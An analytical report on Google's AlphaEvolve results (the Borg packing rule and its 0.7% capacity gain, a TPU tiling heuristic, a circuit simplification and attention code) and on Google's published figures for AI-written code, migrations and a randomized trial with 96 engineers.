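The terms c and m determine which of the two balanced machines scores higher. They are smaller when the job would take a smaller share of the free capacity, so the machine with 16 processors wins. These terms add up to at most 2, because a feasible job can't take more than all of the free capacity. The imbalance terms have no upper limit. If one fraction is more than about 3.7 times the other, the machine scores worse than any perfectly balanced machine, even one that the job would fill completely. But if one fraction is only 20% larger than the other, the penalty rises by only about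 0.03, so among roughly balanced machines the rule picks more or less the emptiest.

This preference is surprising in a rule meant to save space. A machine with exactly 4 processors and 16 GB free would fit the example job and strand nothing, yet it scores −4, below both of the other balanced machines. Best fit would choose it, and so would the FunSearch rules, which accept near-perfect fits. The printed code also names c and m "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual", although a residual is normally what remains and the code calculates what the job would take. If the fractions measured what remained, the same formula would favor tight fits. Novikov and colleagues don't discuss this. They describe the function as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so it may work well there for reasons that are not visible in the formula.

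Borg's other objectives may also explain part of it. According to Ling and colleagues, Borg compares machines on one criterion at a time, moving to the next only to break a tie, and packing is among the last. If AlphaEvolve's rule ranks as low, it chooses only among machines that have tied on every criterion Google considers more important. A higher criterion could, for instance, hold empty machines back for large jobs. But Ling and colleagues were describing virtual machines, and in 2015 the vast majority of Borg's work ran outside them. Google has not said where the new rule ranks for other jobs.

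### The tests and the 0.7% figure

AlphaEvolve's search began with the packing rule that Borg was already using. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science work, said in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* that some of Google's best researchers and engineers had designed such rules, because the rules strongly affect how much of its computing capacity the company can use. So the starting point was probably much better than a textbook method such as best fit.

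Novikov and colleagues scored each candidate by running it in a simulator of Google's data centers, using historical snapshots of the jobs and machines across the company's fleet. Google had long been able to run this kind of test. Verma and colleagues describe a simulator containing a complete copy of Borg's central control software. Engineers could load it with a saved state of a real cell and check how many more jobs of a given type would fit, or whether a planned change would push out important work. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether AlphaEvolve used the same program.

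Google next tested the evolved rule on recent workloads not used in the search, to guard against overfitting to the historical snapshots. The new rule beat the one in production, and Google introduced it across the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources, capacity that would otherwise have been stranded.

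For a cell of 10,000 machines, 0.7% is the capacity of 70 machines, gained without buying or powering new ones. This makes room for more jobs of every kind, from email to web search, but doesn't make any individual job run faster. The figure is also weak evidence about AI training, because the formula contains only processors and memory, and Google has not said whether its "compute resources" include TPUs. Nor has Google said how it combines idle processors and idle memory into one percentage.

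Novikov and colleagues give no confidence range for the 0.7% and don't say how much the gain varied between cells or over time. They don't publish the old rule, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from a good new rule and how much from a weakness in the old one. They also leave out the simulator's estimate, the period of the later measurements, and the rollout date.

The missing confidence range matters because the effects of changes to a scheduler are hard to measure. Ling and colleagues explain that the workload and the number of machines in a pool change constantly, so a metric can improve after an update for unrelated reasons. They were testing a different change to Borg, one that uses predictions of how long each virtual machine will run. In three pools, they applied it to half the machines and compared the halves. The share of empty machines, which Google needs for large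 jobs and for maintenance, rose by 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 percentage points, all statistically significant.

To test the effect on stranding, Ling and colleagues applied the change to an entire pool and compared it with a statistical forecast of what would have happened without the change. They didn't split the pool because Google's measure of stranding is accurate only for a whole pool. For this measure, simulation software adds typical virtual machines until no more will fit, then counts the processors and memory left over. Stranded processor capacity fell by 3% (95% confidence interval 0.49% to 5.5%), and stranded memory fell by 2% (0.23% to 3.8%).

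If the AlphaEvolve figure is on a similar scale, an effect of 0.7% in a single pool would be too small to distinguish from noise at that precision. An average over Google's whole fleet could be far more precise, but readers can't verify that. Protecting business secrets doesn't fully explain the omission, because Ling and colleagues kept sensitive numbers out of their paper by reporting only relative changes and still gave p-values and intervals.

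It is also unclear what Google compared the new rule with once every machine was using it. Unless the company kept some cells on the old rule, any later estimate of the continuing gain must depend on simulation or on a comparison with the past. Either method could be sound, and Google has both the records and a financial reason to get the answer right. The size of the gain is also believable, since other changes to Borg had produced larger ones. The figure is best read as a plausible company estimate of a small improvement, with an unknown margin of error.

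### Why Google could risk it, and why it wanted code

A mistake in Borg could affect nearly everything Google runs, but the scheduler's design limited the harm a bad packing rule could do. Borg first checks which machines can run a job, and the rule only ranks those machines, so it can't send a job to one with too little memory or the wrong type of processor. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction".

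A placement is correct here as long as the chosen machine can run the job. A poor ranking could still waste capacity, keep large jobs waiting, or crowd together jobs that need room to grow. Those failures would gradually reduce efficiency. Engineers could measure the loss in the simulator beforehand and reverse it by restoring the old formula.

Kohli said the scheduling problem had helped motivate DeepMind's work on searching for programs. Google could instead have used reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaChip, to train a neural network to assign jobs to computers. But Kohli said engineers would not know how to debug the network if something broke, and would prefer code they could read and run.

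Kohli also said that a typical reinforcement learning agent "might get better results" on such a problem but would be harder to interpret. Novikov and colleagues instead report that AlphaEvolve's code performed better than the reinforcement learning approach and was also easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. The two accounts are compatible if Kohli was speaking generally and Novikov and colleagues were describing a particular test. But Novikov and colleagues give no results from such a test, so the practical advantages of code are better supported than its advantage in performance.

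Those advantages are considerable for a formula this short. An engineer can calculate a score by hand, as in the table above, and see why one machine scored higher than another. During an outage, that is more useful to the engineer on call than knowing why the formula suits Google's workloads, which would take experiments to learn, as Herrmann and Pallez found with FunSearch's packing rules.

Google did allow a less readable component into Borg when its role was narrow. The change that Ling and colleagues tested relies on a model made of many decision trees, trained on about a million examples, to predict how much longer a virtual machine will run. Each prediction typically takes about nine microseconds. According to Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, an ordinary scoring function then uses these predictions to favor machines where all the work should end at a similar time.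 Because people wrote the rule that acts on the predictions, engineers can at least see how a wrong prediction led to a bad placement.

### Dating the undisclosed year

In the announcement of 14 May 2025, Novikov and colleagues described the scheduling rule as "now in production for over a year". It must therefore have been in use before 14 May 2024, more than twelve months before the first public statement about it. No public source gives the start date.

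The same post hints that the start was not much earlier. It describes the data-center, chip and training results together as algorithms that Google had deployed "over the past year". Strictly, that conflicts with the "over a year" given for the scheduling rule, but the two phrases are roughly consistent if the rollout was in the spring of 2024 or shortly before.

In announcing FunSearch on 14 December 2023, Fawzi and Romera Paredes described data-center scheduling only as a possible use. If the scheduling rule was not yet in production, Google deployed it between then and mid-May 2024, 12 to 17 months before announcing it. This range is an estimate, because they may have known of an internal use and left it out, in which case the lag was longer.

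"In production" is also imprecise. Google introduced the virtual-machine change in waves, starting with a few pools, and probably rolled out the new packing rule in stages too. The year could be counted from the first live cell or from the end of the rollout. Either way, Google had the rule for some time before that year began, because the search, the simulations and the test on unseen workloads all came before deployment.

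Google said that the scheduling rule, which an early version of AlphaEvolve produced, had been in use for over a year. It gave that length of time only for the rule, not for the training kernel or the TPU circuit. On the day of the announcement, the technology news site VentureBeat stretched the claim to AlphaEvolve as a whole, which it said had been "quietly at work inside Google for over a year". The same article described the kernel and the circuit.

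The version of AlphaEvolve described in the white paper differs somewhat from the one that found the rule. Novikov and colleagues credit "an early version" with the discovery. The later version used Gemini 2.0 models, none of which were available to the public until the rule had been in production for at least half a year. In a post on its Gemini models, Google (2025) dates the first experimental release of 2.0 Flash to December 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Google expands access to Gemini 2.0 AI models and debuts experimental versions* (2025) reported the general release of 2.0 Flash and the experimental release of 2.0 Pro on 5 February 2025.

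An older model almost certainly wrote the rule. Release dates alone can't prove this, because companies use models internally before releasing them, but Google would have needed a newer model more than six months before its release, plus time for testing and rollout, which would be a long lead. Google has not named the model. It could have been a PaLM 2 model, the family FunSearch used in 2023, or one of the first Gemini models. Google introduced its first Flash model in May 2024, so the early version may not have paired a fast model with a stronger one, as AlphaEvolve later did.

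A language model that was already outdated when Google announced AlphaEvolve was good enough to improve scheduling across the company's entire fleet. The task also didn't need AlphaEvolve's ability to edit whole files of code, since the rule is a single short function. Google has not made public where FunSearch ended and the "early version" of AlphaEvolve began.

A few non-exhaustive web searches found no public mention of the rule's use before 14 May 2025. Two Google publications from December 2024 would have been natural places to mention it. Fawzi and Romera Paredes' post on FunSearch was updated that month with newer work on programming contests and a method for tuning functions. The update did not mention Borg, and the post still described data-center scheduling as a possible application, although a rule from the same line of research had been scheduling Google's jobs for more than six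 months.

The other publication, by Ling and colleagues, describes how Borg packs virtual machines but does not include a formula written by a language model. Novikov and colleagues say that Google introduced AlphaEvolve's rule to the entire fleet, though it may have applied only to other kinds of jobs. Neither paper explains how the two methods relate. Google had used Ling and colleagues' change across one family of virtual machines for about a year before they published it, so AlphaEvolve's rule was not the only improvement to Borg that Google kept private for that long.

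Google has not since published a start date for the scheduling rule. In a progress report of 7 May 2026, Novikov and colleagues listed many newer uses of AlphaEvolve, including work on TPU design and database storage, but did not give this date or update the figure for the rule's savings.

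## 2024 to 2026: what Google published about Gemini tools for its own engineers

While the scheduling rule ran without any known public mention, Google was reporting gains from AI in its own software development. On 29 October 2024, when the rule had been in production for at least five months, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. Investors wanted such evidence. McKenna (2024) noted in Fortune that some people accused technology companies of promoting AI on earnings calls without reporting any tangible effect on productivity or savings.

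### The everyday tools

Code completion is the most popular of Google's internal coding tools. As an engineer types, a model suggests the rest of the line, or several lines, in grey text, and the engineer presses a key to accept. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, report that engineers accepted 38% of the suggestions and that AI completed 67% of code characters, according to this formula:

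share = accepted characters / (accepted characters + typed characters)

Other tools work at later stages. Colleagues review each change and leave comments before it enters Google's shared code. A model can propose an edit that resolves a comment, and engineers used this help for more than 8% of comments. Smart Paste adapts pasted code to the surrounding code and accounted for about 2% of the code in Google's editor. Engineers can also select code and describe the change they want in plain English, or ask for a fix when a program fails to build.

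Google trained models for these tools on records of its engineers' work, including edits, review comments, and failed builds with the changes that fixed them. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues don't say which model each everyday tool used, but for larger jobs they used a version of Gemini that Google had trained further on its internal code. Later Google papers describe agents, in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as editing a file and running a test, and uses each result to choose the next action. Those agents ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025 and on Gemini 3 Pro in 2026.

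### From a quarter of new code to three quarters

Computer Weekly quoted Pichai's October 2024 statement. Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) reported his April 2026 statement, which EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) dates to 22 April. The February figure comes from Tech4Gamers' *CEO Of Google Announces That AI Now Generates 75%* (2026).

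| Date | AI's share of new code | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2024 | "more than a quarter" | Yes: "reviewed and accepted by engineers" |
| 2025 | Around 30% | Unclear |
| Autumn 2025 | 50%, a figure Pichai gave in April 2026 | Implied by the April 2026 wording |
| 4 February 2026 | About 50%, from the chief financial officer | Unclear |
| 22 April 2026 | 75%, "AI-generated and approved by engineers" | Yes |

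If the February figure was current, AI's share rose by half in eleven weeks. The finance chief may simply have repeated the autumn number.

All these figures cover only new code, not the billions of lines Google already had. It is also unclear whether Google was counting characters, lines or whole changes, and the choice can make an enormous difference. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) examines 38,156 changes that Google made so that its software could run on a second type of processor. Conventional automation, without a language model, produced 84% of those changes but only 14% of the changed lines. Nineteen trivial changes, including the deletion of a tool that was no longer needed, made up almost a third of all the changed lines.

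The October 2024 figure of "more than a quarter" is far below the 67% that Google's researchers published three months later. The two figures may also differ because they use different units or treat code that nobody types differently. The researchers' formula excludes code that engineers paste in and code that other software generates.

The way engineers produced AI-generated code also changed. In 2024, AI mostly suggested code as engineers typed. By April 2026, Pichai was calling the workflow "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* says that Google's engineers use Gemini, but cites a Business Insider report that some Google DeepMind staff may use Anthropic's Claude Code.

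In October 2026, Pichai said that the percentage of code written by AI was no longer relevant and that Google now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). Those are better measures, but they are harder for outsiders to compare from year to year.

### A randomized trial with 96 engineers

Google's researchers had tested the effect on speed directly in the summer of 2024. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, recruited 96 full-time Google engineers who had worked there for at least a year and knew C++. They trained everyone to use code completion, Smart Paste and editing by plain-English instruction, then told a random half to switch these tools on for a set task and the other half to switch them off.

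The participants started from an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines. They had to add a service that recorded a made-up product's messages in Google's internal storage, and the task ended when all the tests passed. The 93 who finished took an average of 96 minutes with the tools and 114 minutes without them, a statistically significant reduction of about 16% (p = 0.038).

Paradis and colleagues' main estimate is that AI reduced the time taken by 21%, after adjusting for seniority, daily hours of coding and how often people already used AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the result is no longer statistically significant after adjustment. An earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, had found a 56% gain, but its participants were freelancers working in a simpler setting. Google's estimate is more relevant to a large company,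 but it is too imprecise to distinguish a large time saving from almost none.

The trial also measured only part of the job, because it excluded the time colleagues would have spent reviewing the code and used tasks meant to take no more than three hours. Paradis and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other tools or later years. The result is best treated as a measurement of mid-2024 suggestion tools, since the agents of 2026 work quite differently.

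### Large code migrations

A migration makes similar changes throughout a large body of code, for example to replace an outdated library. The work is repetitive, and tests can catch many of the mistakes, so it suits language models for some of the same reasons that scheduling suited AlphaEvolve. Engineers still read every change, though.

*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes one such project. Google stored many identification numbers in a 32-bit format, which can't go above 2,147,483,647, and was going to run out of new numbers. Moving one type of number to a 64-bit format by hand had once taken about two years.

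The new system ran every night. It used an index of Google's code to find places that referred to a number directly or through up to five steps. A fixed version of Gemini then made three attempts to rewrite each file, and the system discarded any attempt that failed to build or broke a test. A developer checked and corrected the remaining changes before sending them to the code's owners for approval.

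Over twelve months, three developers used the system to migrate 39 types of number, in 595 code changes:

| Who wrote the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 214 | 36% |
| The model first, then a person | 229 | 38% |
| A person alone | 152 | 26% |

Ziftci and colleagues report that the model generated 74% of the changes, although people had to rework more than half of those. By a stricter count of edited characters, the model did 69% of the work. The three developers estimated that they had spent half as much time as on earlier manual migrations. This is an informed guess, since nobody timed them, and they had some reason to favor the tool because their feedback had helped to shape it.

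Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues describe an earlier stage of the same project and several others. In one of the others, Google updated 5,359 test files in three months, and about 87% of the AI-written code was committed unchanged. Engineers couldn't review changes as fast as the model produced them, so the team limited how many it generated each week. In another, which replaced a library for handling dates and times, experts estimated a saving of 89% on the simpler groups of files.

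Agents did less well on the processor migration. Christopher and colleagues built an agent called CogniPort to repair programs that failed to build or failed their tests on the new processors. To test it, they undid 245 fixes by Google's engineers and checked whether the agent could solve the same problems. It succeeded in 30% of cases.

*A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google used agents to move its own AI models from TensorFlow, an older framework for building them, to JAX, which works better with TPUs. One agent plans the move, a second splits the plan into manageable pieces, and a third writes and tests the code. Google still has thousands of models to convert, and converting them by hand would take experts hundreds of years of combined work.

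| Model | Expert working alone | Agents, then expert review and repair | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First YouTube model | About 16 hours | About 2 hours | 8 times |
| Second YouTube model | About 32 hours | About 5 hours | 6.4 times |
| Small open-source models | Estimates only | Estimates only | 1.7 times |

The gains were smallest for the small models because there was little manual work to save, and someone still had to read the code. On the largest models, the agents also left more for people to repair. In a separate test on six YouTube models, an AI judge checked each converted model against a list of required features. The agents scored 95% on one of the small models but 65% and 59% on the two large ones. A single agent without special instructions scored 9% and 22% on those two.

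These large savings are a clear example of a self-applied gain, since Gemini is helping to maintain Google's other AI models. But the timings come from only two models, which people had already converted by hand. The researchers had also based the agents' instructions on two hand-converted YouTube models. If these were the same two, the agents had an unusually good guide. Many of the converted models were not yet in use, so hidden errors could still reduce the savings.

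The Decoder reports that Google also claimed in April 2026 to have finished a complex migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier. That may be the same project.

### Why 75% of the code is not 75% more output

Writing code takes up only part of an engineer's week. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours, spending 10 on writing code and 30 on design, debugging, reviews and meetings. AI now writes 75% of the code, and instructing it and checking the result takes the engineer a fifth of the time it used to take to write that code by hand. The engineer spends 2.5 hours writing the remaining quarter of the code and 1.5 hours on the AI's part, or 4 hours in all.

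| Hours for the same work | Before | With AI | With AI and 3 more hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Everything else | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 40 | 34 | 37 |
| Rise in output per hour | | 18% | 8% |

In general, if a task takes up a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here *p* is 0.25 and *s* is 2.5, so the overall speedup is a factor of 1.18. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the factor would be only 1.33, because the other 30 hours of work would remain. To raise it further, AI has to speed up that work too, as an agent that debugs and tests its own code might.

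Pichai's estimate shows a similar gap. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025 that AI had increased Google's engineering velocity by about 10%, at a time when it was generating roughly 30% of the new code. With a 30% share, the example above would give a 6% gain before any extra review, so 10% is believable. Google has not published the data behind his estimate.

Faster engineering speeds up research by a smaller amount, because engineering is only part of a research project. In a hypothetical 20-week project with 5 weeks of engineering and 15 weeks of waiting for training runs and interpreting results, engineering that is 18% faster would save about five days and speed up the whole project by only 4%. Google DeepMind addressed research speed separately in October 2026.

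Heavy use of AI can still go along with a large rise in completed changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied developers at another company, which had told them to double their output with AI. Completed changes per developer rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. However, new AI models came out during the same period, and the study could not fully separate their effect from other factors. Spending on one AI tool also rose about twentyfold in nine months, to $856 per developer per month. The number of changes doesn't measure their value, and developers told to double their output have a reason to make each change smaller.

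The share of code written by AI can also understate what AI contributes. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues say that their tools helped finish migrations that had been stuck for years. They also found that a flawed first draft could save time by showing where changes were needed, even if engineers rewrote much of it.

### Two kinds of disclosure

Google published its coding figures fairly quickly but did not announce the scheduling rule for more than a year. It ran the randomized trial in June and July 2024 and published the results that October. AI-written migrations were entering Google's code by the first quarter of 2024, and a detailed paper on them followed in January 2025.

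Google did publish some of its work on AI in its data centers. It had already released figures for AlphaChip, and in March 2025, two months before the AlphaEvolve announcement, its researchers released a paper on ECO, a system that uses language models to make data-center software more efficient. Google uses ECO to automate some of these improvements, according to Christopher and colleagues. So Google had no general policy of hiding such work, but it did not regularly publish a measure of AI's effect on its infrastructure comparable to the share of new code.

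The code share couldn't have filled that gap. A seven-line scheduling rule would add almost nothing to any count of new code at a company that changed about 700,000 lines for the processor migration alone, however much capacity the rule saved.

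## May 2025: what Google announced and what outsiders could check

On 14 May 2025, Google published the first figures for AlphaEvolve's effect on its own computing. Besides the scheduling rule and its 0.7% saving, Novikov and colleagues presented three engineering results: a faster step in Gemini's training, a simpler TPU circuit, and faster code for running a trained model on graphics processors (GPUs). They also presented new results in mathematics. Outsiders could check the mathematics themselves, but they had little more than Google's description of the engineering.

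### A tiling rule for Gemini's training

Training a language model involves multiplying very large matrices many times. These matrices don't fit into a TPU's fastest memory, so the kernel divides each multiplication into smaller tiles. The tiles have to be small enough to fit in the fast memory, but if they are too small, the chip spends much of its time fetching data.

In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues explain why it is hard to choose a good tile size. The choice depends on the shape of the matrices, the sizes the chip handles best, the memory that neighboring operations need, and details of the compiler (the software that turns code into machine instructions). A program can time many tile sizes for one shape and keep the fastest, but researchers must wait for a new search whenever they change the shape. Alternatively, an expert can write a heuristic that immediately picks a tile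 size for any shape, but writing one takes deep knowledge of both the kernel and the chip.

AlphaEvolve searched for a better heuristic for choosing the kernel's tiling. Google collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, ran the search on half of them, and kept the other half to test the result. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs with each candidate heuristic. A bad heuristic could slow the kernel but couldn't make its results wrong, because AlphaEvolve could change only the tiling and not the multiplication itself.

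On average, the evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster than the experts' rule had. This reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%, and Google put the rule into production. Together, the two percentages suggest how much of the training time the kernel had taken up. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%, of its own running time. If the kernel's original share of training time was *f*, then

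f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

f ≈ 0.053

The kernel therefore took about 5% of training time. Novikov told VentureBeat the team had optimized the kernel's "practical running time" by 23%. If that means the kernel took 23% less time, its share was 4.3%. Both estimates assume the average speedup applies to the shapes that Gemini's training uses most, which Google has not confirmed. Even a kernel that took no time would shorten training by only about 5%, so larger savings have to come from other parts of the process.

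Google held half of the shapes back from the search, which is a safeguard against overfitting. In one of the programming contests that Pelleriti and colleagues rescored on hidden tests, the open system OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its visible score rose. However, Novikov and colleagues don't report results separately for the two halves of their shapes, so readers can't tell how well the tiling rule did on the half held back.

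Google's two accounts also differ on how much engineering time AlphaEvolve saved. In the announcement, Novikov and colleagues say that optimizing a kernel went from "weeks of expert effort" to days of automated experiments. In the white paper, the original time is "several months". If "days" meant three days, that would be a 7-fold speedup from three weeks but a 30-fold speedup from three months. Neither account gives the number of engineers or the time they needed to collect the shapes and build the evaluator. The time saved could still matter more than the 1%, since every new chip needs new kernels, but Google has not published a measurement of it.

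### A TPU circuit that later tools also simplified

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a language called Verilog, and software called a synthesis tool turns the description into a network of logic gates. Google gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. Engineers had already optimized this circuit heavily, and the goal was to reduce its area and power use without changing what it calculates.

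AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from a circuit. Google has not published the circuit, but a made-up example shows the idea. A number that never exceeds 127 fits into seven binary digits, so if a circuit sets aside eight, the eighth is always zero. Removing it saves a little space and power without changing any answer. Because nobody can patch a mistake in a finished chip, the new version had to pass what Novikov and colleagues call "robust verification methods", and TPU designers confirmed that it was correct. Google then integrated it into an upcoming TPU.

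According to the white paper, synthesis tools had "independently caught" the same improvement at a later stage of the design. They would probably have removed those bits from the finished chip even without AlphaEvolve, so the saving in area and power may have been close to zero. Google gives no figure for either. The remaining benefit is a cleaner description earlier in the process, which could save engineers some work.

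Novikov and colleagues left this qualification out of the announcement, and VentureBeat omitted it from its report that day. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a language model found a valid simplification in an expert-made circuit, but one that existing tools could also find. People who read only the announcement and that report would reasonably conclude instead that AI had made a TPU smaller or more efficient. Google reported wider use of AlphaEvolve in TPU design in 2026.

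### Attention code for GPUs

The remaining engineering result concerns attention, the calculation that most language models use to combine information from different parts of their input. FlashAttention is a common way to do this calculation while moving less data to and from memory. Google's engineers write it in readable code, which a compiler called XLA translates through several intermediate versions, each closer to machine instructions.

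AlphaEvolve directly edited intermediate versions of the code that the compiler had already optimized. These versions exist for debugging, and people don't normally edit them. The code was for inference (running a model after training) with an important model that ran at large scale on GPUs.

Here AlphaEvolve could change the calculation itself, so Google needed stronger checks than for the tiling rule. Google compared each edited version's results with the original's on random inputs. Random tests can miss a rare error, so human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Novikov and colleagues don't explain how the experts did this.

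The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. The combined speedup must lie between those figures, but readers can't calculate it without knowing how long each part took. The announcement gives only the larger gain, as "up to" 32.5%.

| Result | Reported gain | Main safeguard | Status in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling rule | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | The rule can't change the multiplication | In production |
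| TPU circuit | No figure | Verification, and checks by TPU designers | Part of an upcoming TPU |
| Attention code | Attention 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster | Random tests, then confirmation by experts | Demonstrated, with no claim of production use |

### The public notebook and Ernest Davis's review

Google published its new mathematical results in an online notebook with code anyone can run. Readers can check the results without trusting Google or AlphaEvolve, or knowing how AlphaEvolve found them. For example, a short program can confirm that each of the 593 spheres in 11 dimensions touches the central one and that none of the 175,528 pairs overlap.

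Google released no such notebook for the engineering results. The white paper includes the seven-line scheduling rule, but not the tiling rule, the Verilog or the attention code. Ernest Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the work in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* less than three weeks after the announcement. Davis found the engineering gains impressive but couldn't evaluate them in depth, partly because Google had given too little information and partly because they were outside Davis's expertise.

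Davis wanted to know how much human time and computing each result had taken, and how many attempts with different settings had come before it, for failures as well as successes. Google had tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, matching the best known answer on about 75% and improving it on about 20%. But it had published the statements of only the 13 problems with improvements, omitting the rest "to avoid clutter". Readers therefore couldn't tell whether Google had tried the kissing problem in dimensions other than 11. There was unusual room for progress in 11 dimensions, because mathematicians had proved only that the answer is at most 868. Georgiev and colleagues' later study of 67 mathematical problems partly answers Davis's request, but it doesn't cover the engineering work.

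Davis was also unsure how well AlphaEvolve works without careful adjustment, since a system with so many settings may take a lot of experience to use. Experiments by Gideoni and colleagues support this concern. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best bound in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained little more than a description of the problem.

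AlphaEvolve's circuit work was in Verilog, and its attention work was in the compiler's own code. Davis, who saw no sign that it had written anything but Python, was mistaken on this point.

### Later work on the 48-multiplication method

The best-known mathematical result was the 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices. Davis doubted its practical value because it uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers, so the count for real matrices would be between 50 and 144.

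Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed this objection within weeks. They relied on the fact that for any invertible matrices *U*, *V* and *W*,

(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W

The *V* and its inverse cancel in the middle, so one multiplication method can be turned into another that uses the same number of multiplications but different coefficients. Dumas and colleagues found matrices that turn all the complex coefficients in AlphaEvolve's method into fractions. Their version works in any number system that allows division by 2, and their paper comes with a program that checks the formulas.

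Whether AlphaEvolve was first is less certain. *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, by the research group Epoch AI, credits it with the first method for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices in 48 multiplications. But Dumas and colleagues mention in a footnote that someone had announced a similar result earlier.

The record also applies only to methods that work on blocks of numbers as well as on single numbers. A post on the MaplePrimes forum, *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, describes a method from 1970 that needs 46 multiplications. It relies on *xy* being equal to *yx*, which is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrices, so it can't be used on a large matrix split into blocks, as AlphaEvolve's method can. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge such methods in a footnote to the white paper, but not in the announcement.

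Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* relayed DeepMind's claim that the new method is faster in some cases. Fewer multiplications don't guarantee this, because a method also needs additions and other simple operations. For two large matrices with *n* rows and columns, the total number of operations is roughly

(1 + a/32) × n^2.7925

Here *a* is the number of other operations in each 4×4 step. The first version without complex numbers needed 315. In *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) reduced this to 204, which lowers the factor in front from 10.84 to 7.375. A standard version of the 1969 method needs about 6 × n^2.8074 operations. By these formulas, the 204-operation version needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about a million rows. Other variants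 from the same paper should break even at much smaller sizes, but require extra steps to convert the data.

Mathematicians have kept building on the result. For example, *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) contains proofs about an infinite family of 48-multiplication methods. So AlphaEvolve's method is correct and useful to researchers, but it has little to do with Google's savings. The 23% kernel speedup came from better tiling, and Google did not claim to use the 48-multiplication method in production.

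### Open versions of AlphaEvolve

By 2 June 2025, the programmer Asankhaya Sharma had released OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Other researchers have since used it. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), for example, describes a search system based on OpenEvolve that tries to fill a grid with as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns.

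*CodeEvolve* shows how close an open system can come to AlphaEvolve's published results. The table gives the better of CodeEvolve's scores from two setups, one with Google's Gemini 2.5 models and one with a smaller model that anyone can download.

| Problem | Goal | AlphaEvolve | CodeEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square, sum of radii | Higher | 2.63586 | **2.63598** |
| 32 circles in a square, sum of radii | Higher | 2.93794 | **2.93956** |
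| 21 circles in a rectangle, sum of radii | Higher | 2.36583 | 2.36583 |
| 11 hexagons in a larger hexagon, side length | Lower | **3.93009** | 3.93794 |
| 12 hexagons in a larger hexagon, side length | Lower | **3.94191** | 4.00001 |
| 16 points on a plane, largest distance / smallest | Lower | 12.88927 | **12.88923** |
| 14 points in space, largest distance / smallest | Lower | 4.16585 | **4.16579** |
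| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | **1.50316** | 1.51343 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | **0.96102** | 0.88110 |

CodeEvolve's four wins over AlphaEvolve are all by less than 0.1%. Its largest loss is by about 8%, on the second autocorrelation inequality. The AlphaEvolve score used in that comparison probably comes from later work, because it is well above the 0.8962 that Google announced in May 2025. In a separate comparison of open systems, CodeEvolve reached 0.90114 on the same inequality, slightly better than Google's original figure.

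With the downloadable model, CodeEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's score for 26 circles after about 900 model calls, at a cost of roughly $6. With the Gemini models, it took about 400 calls and $35. These runs had the advantage of newer models than the Gemini 2.0 pair in Google's white paper. Gideoni and colleagues point out that the training data for Gemini 2.5 ends in January 2025, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the Gemini results.

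These projects are good evidence that the general method works, because people outside Google implemented it in their own code, ran it with several different models, and got results close to Google's. That makes it more plausible that AlphaEvolve could find a better tiling rule.

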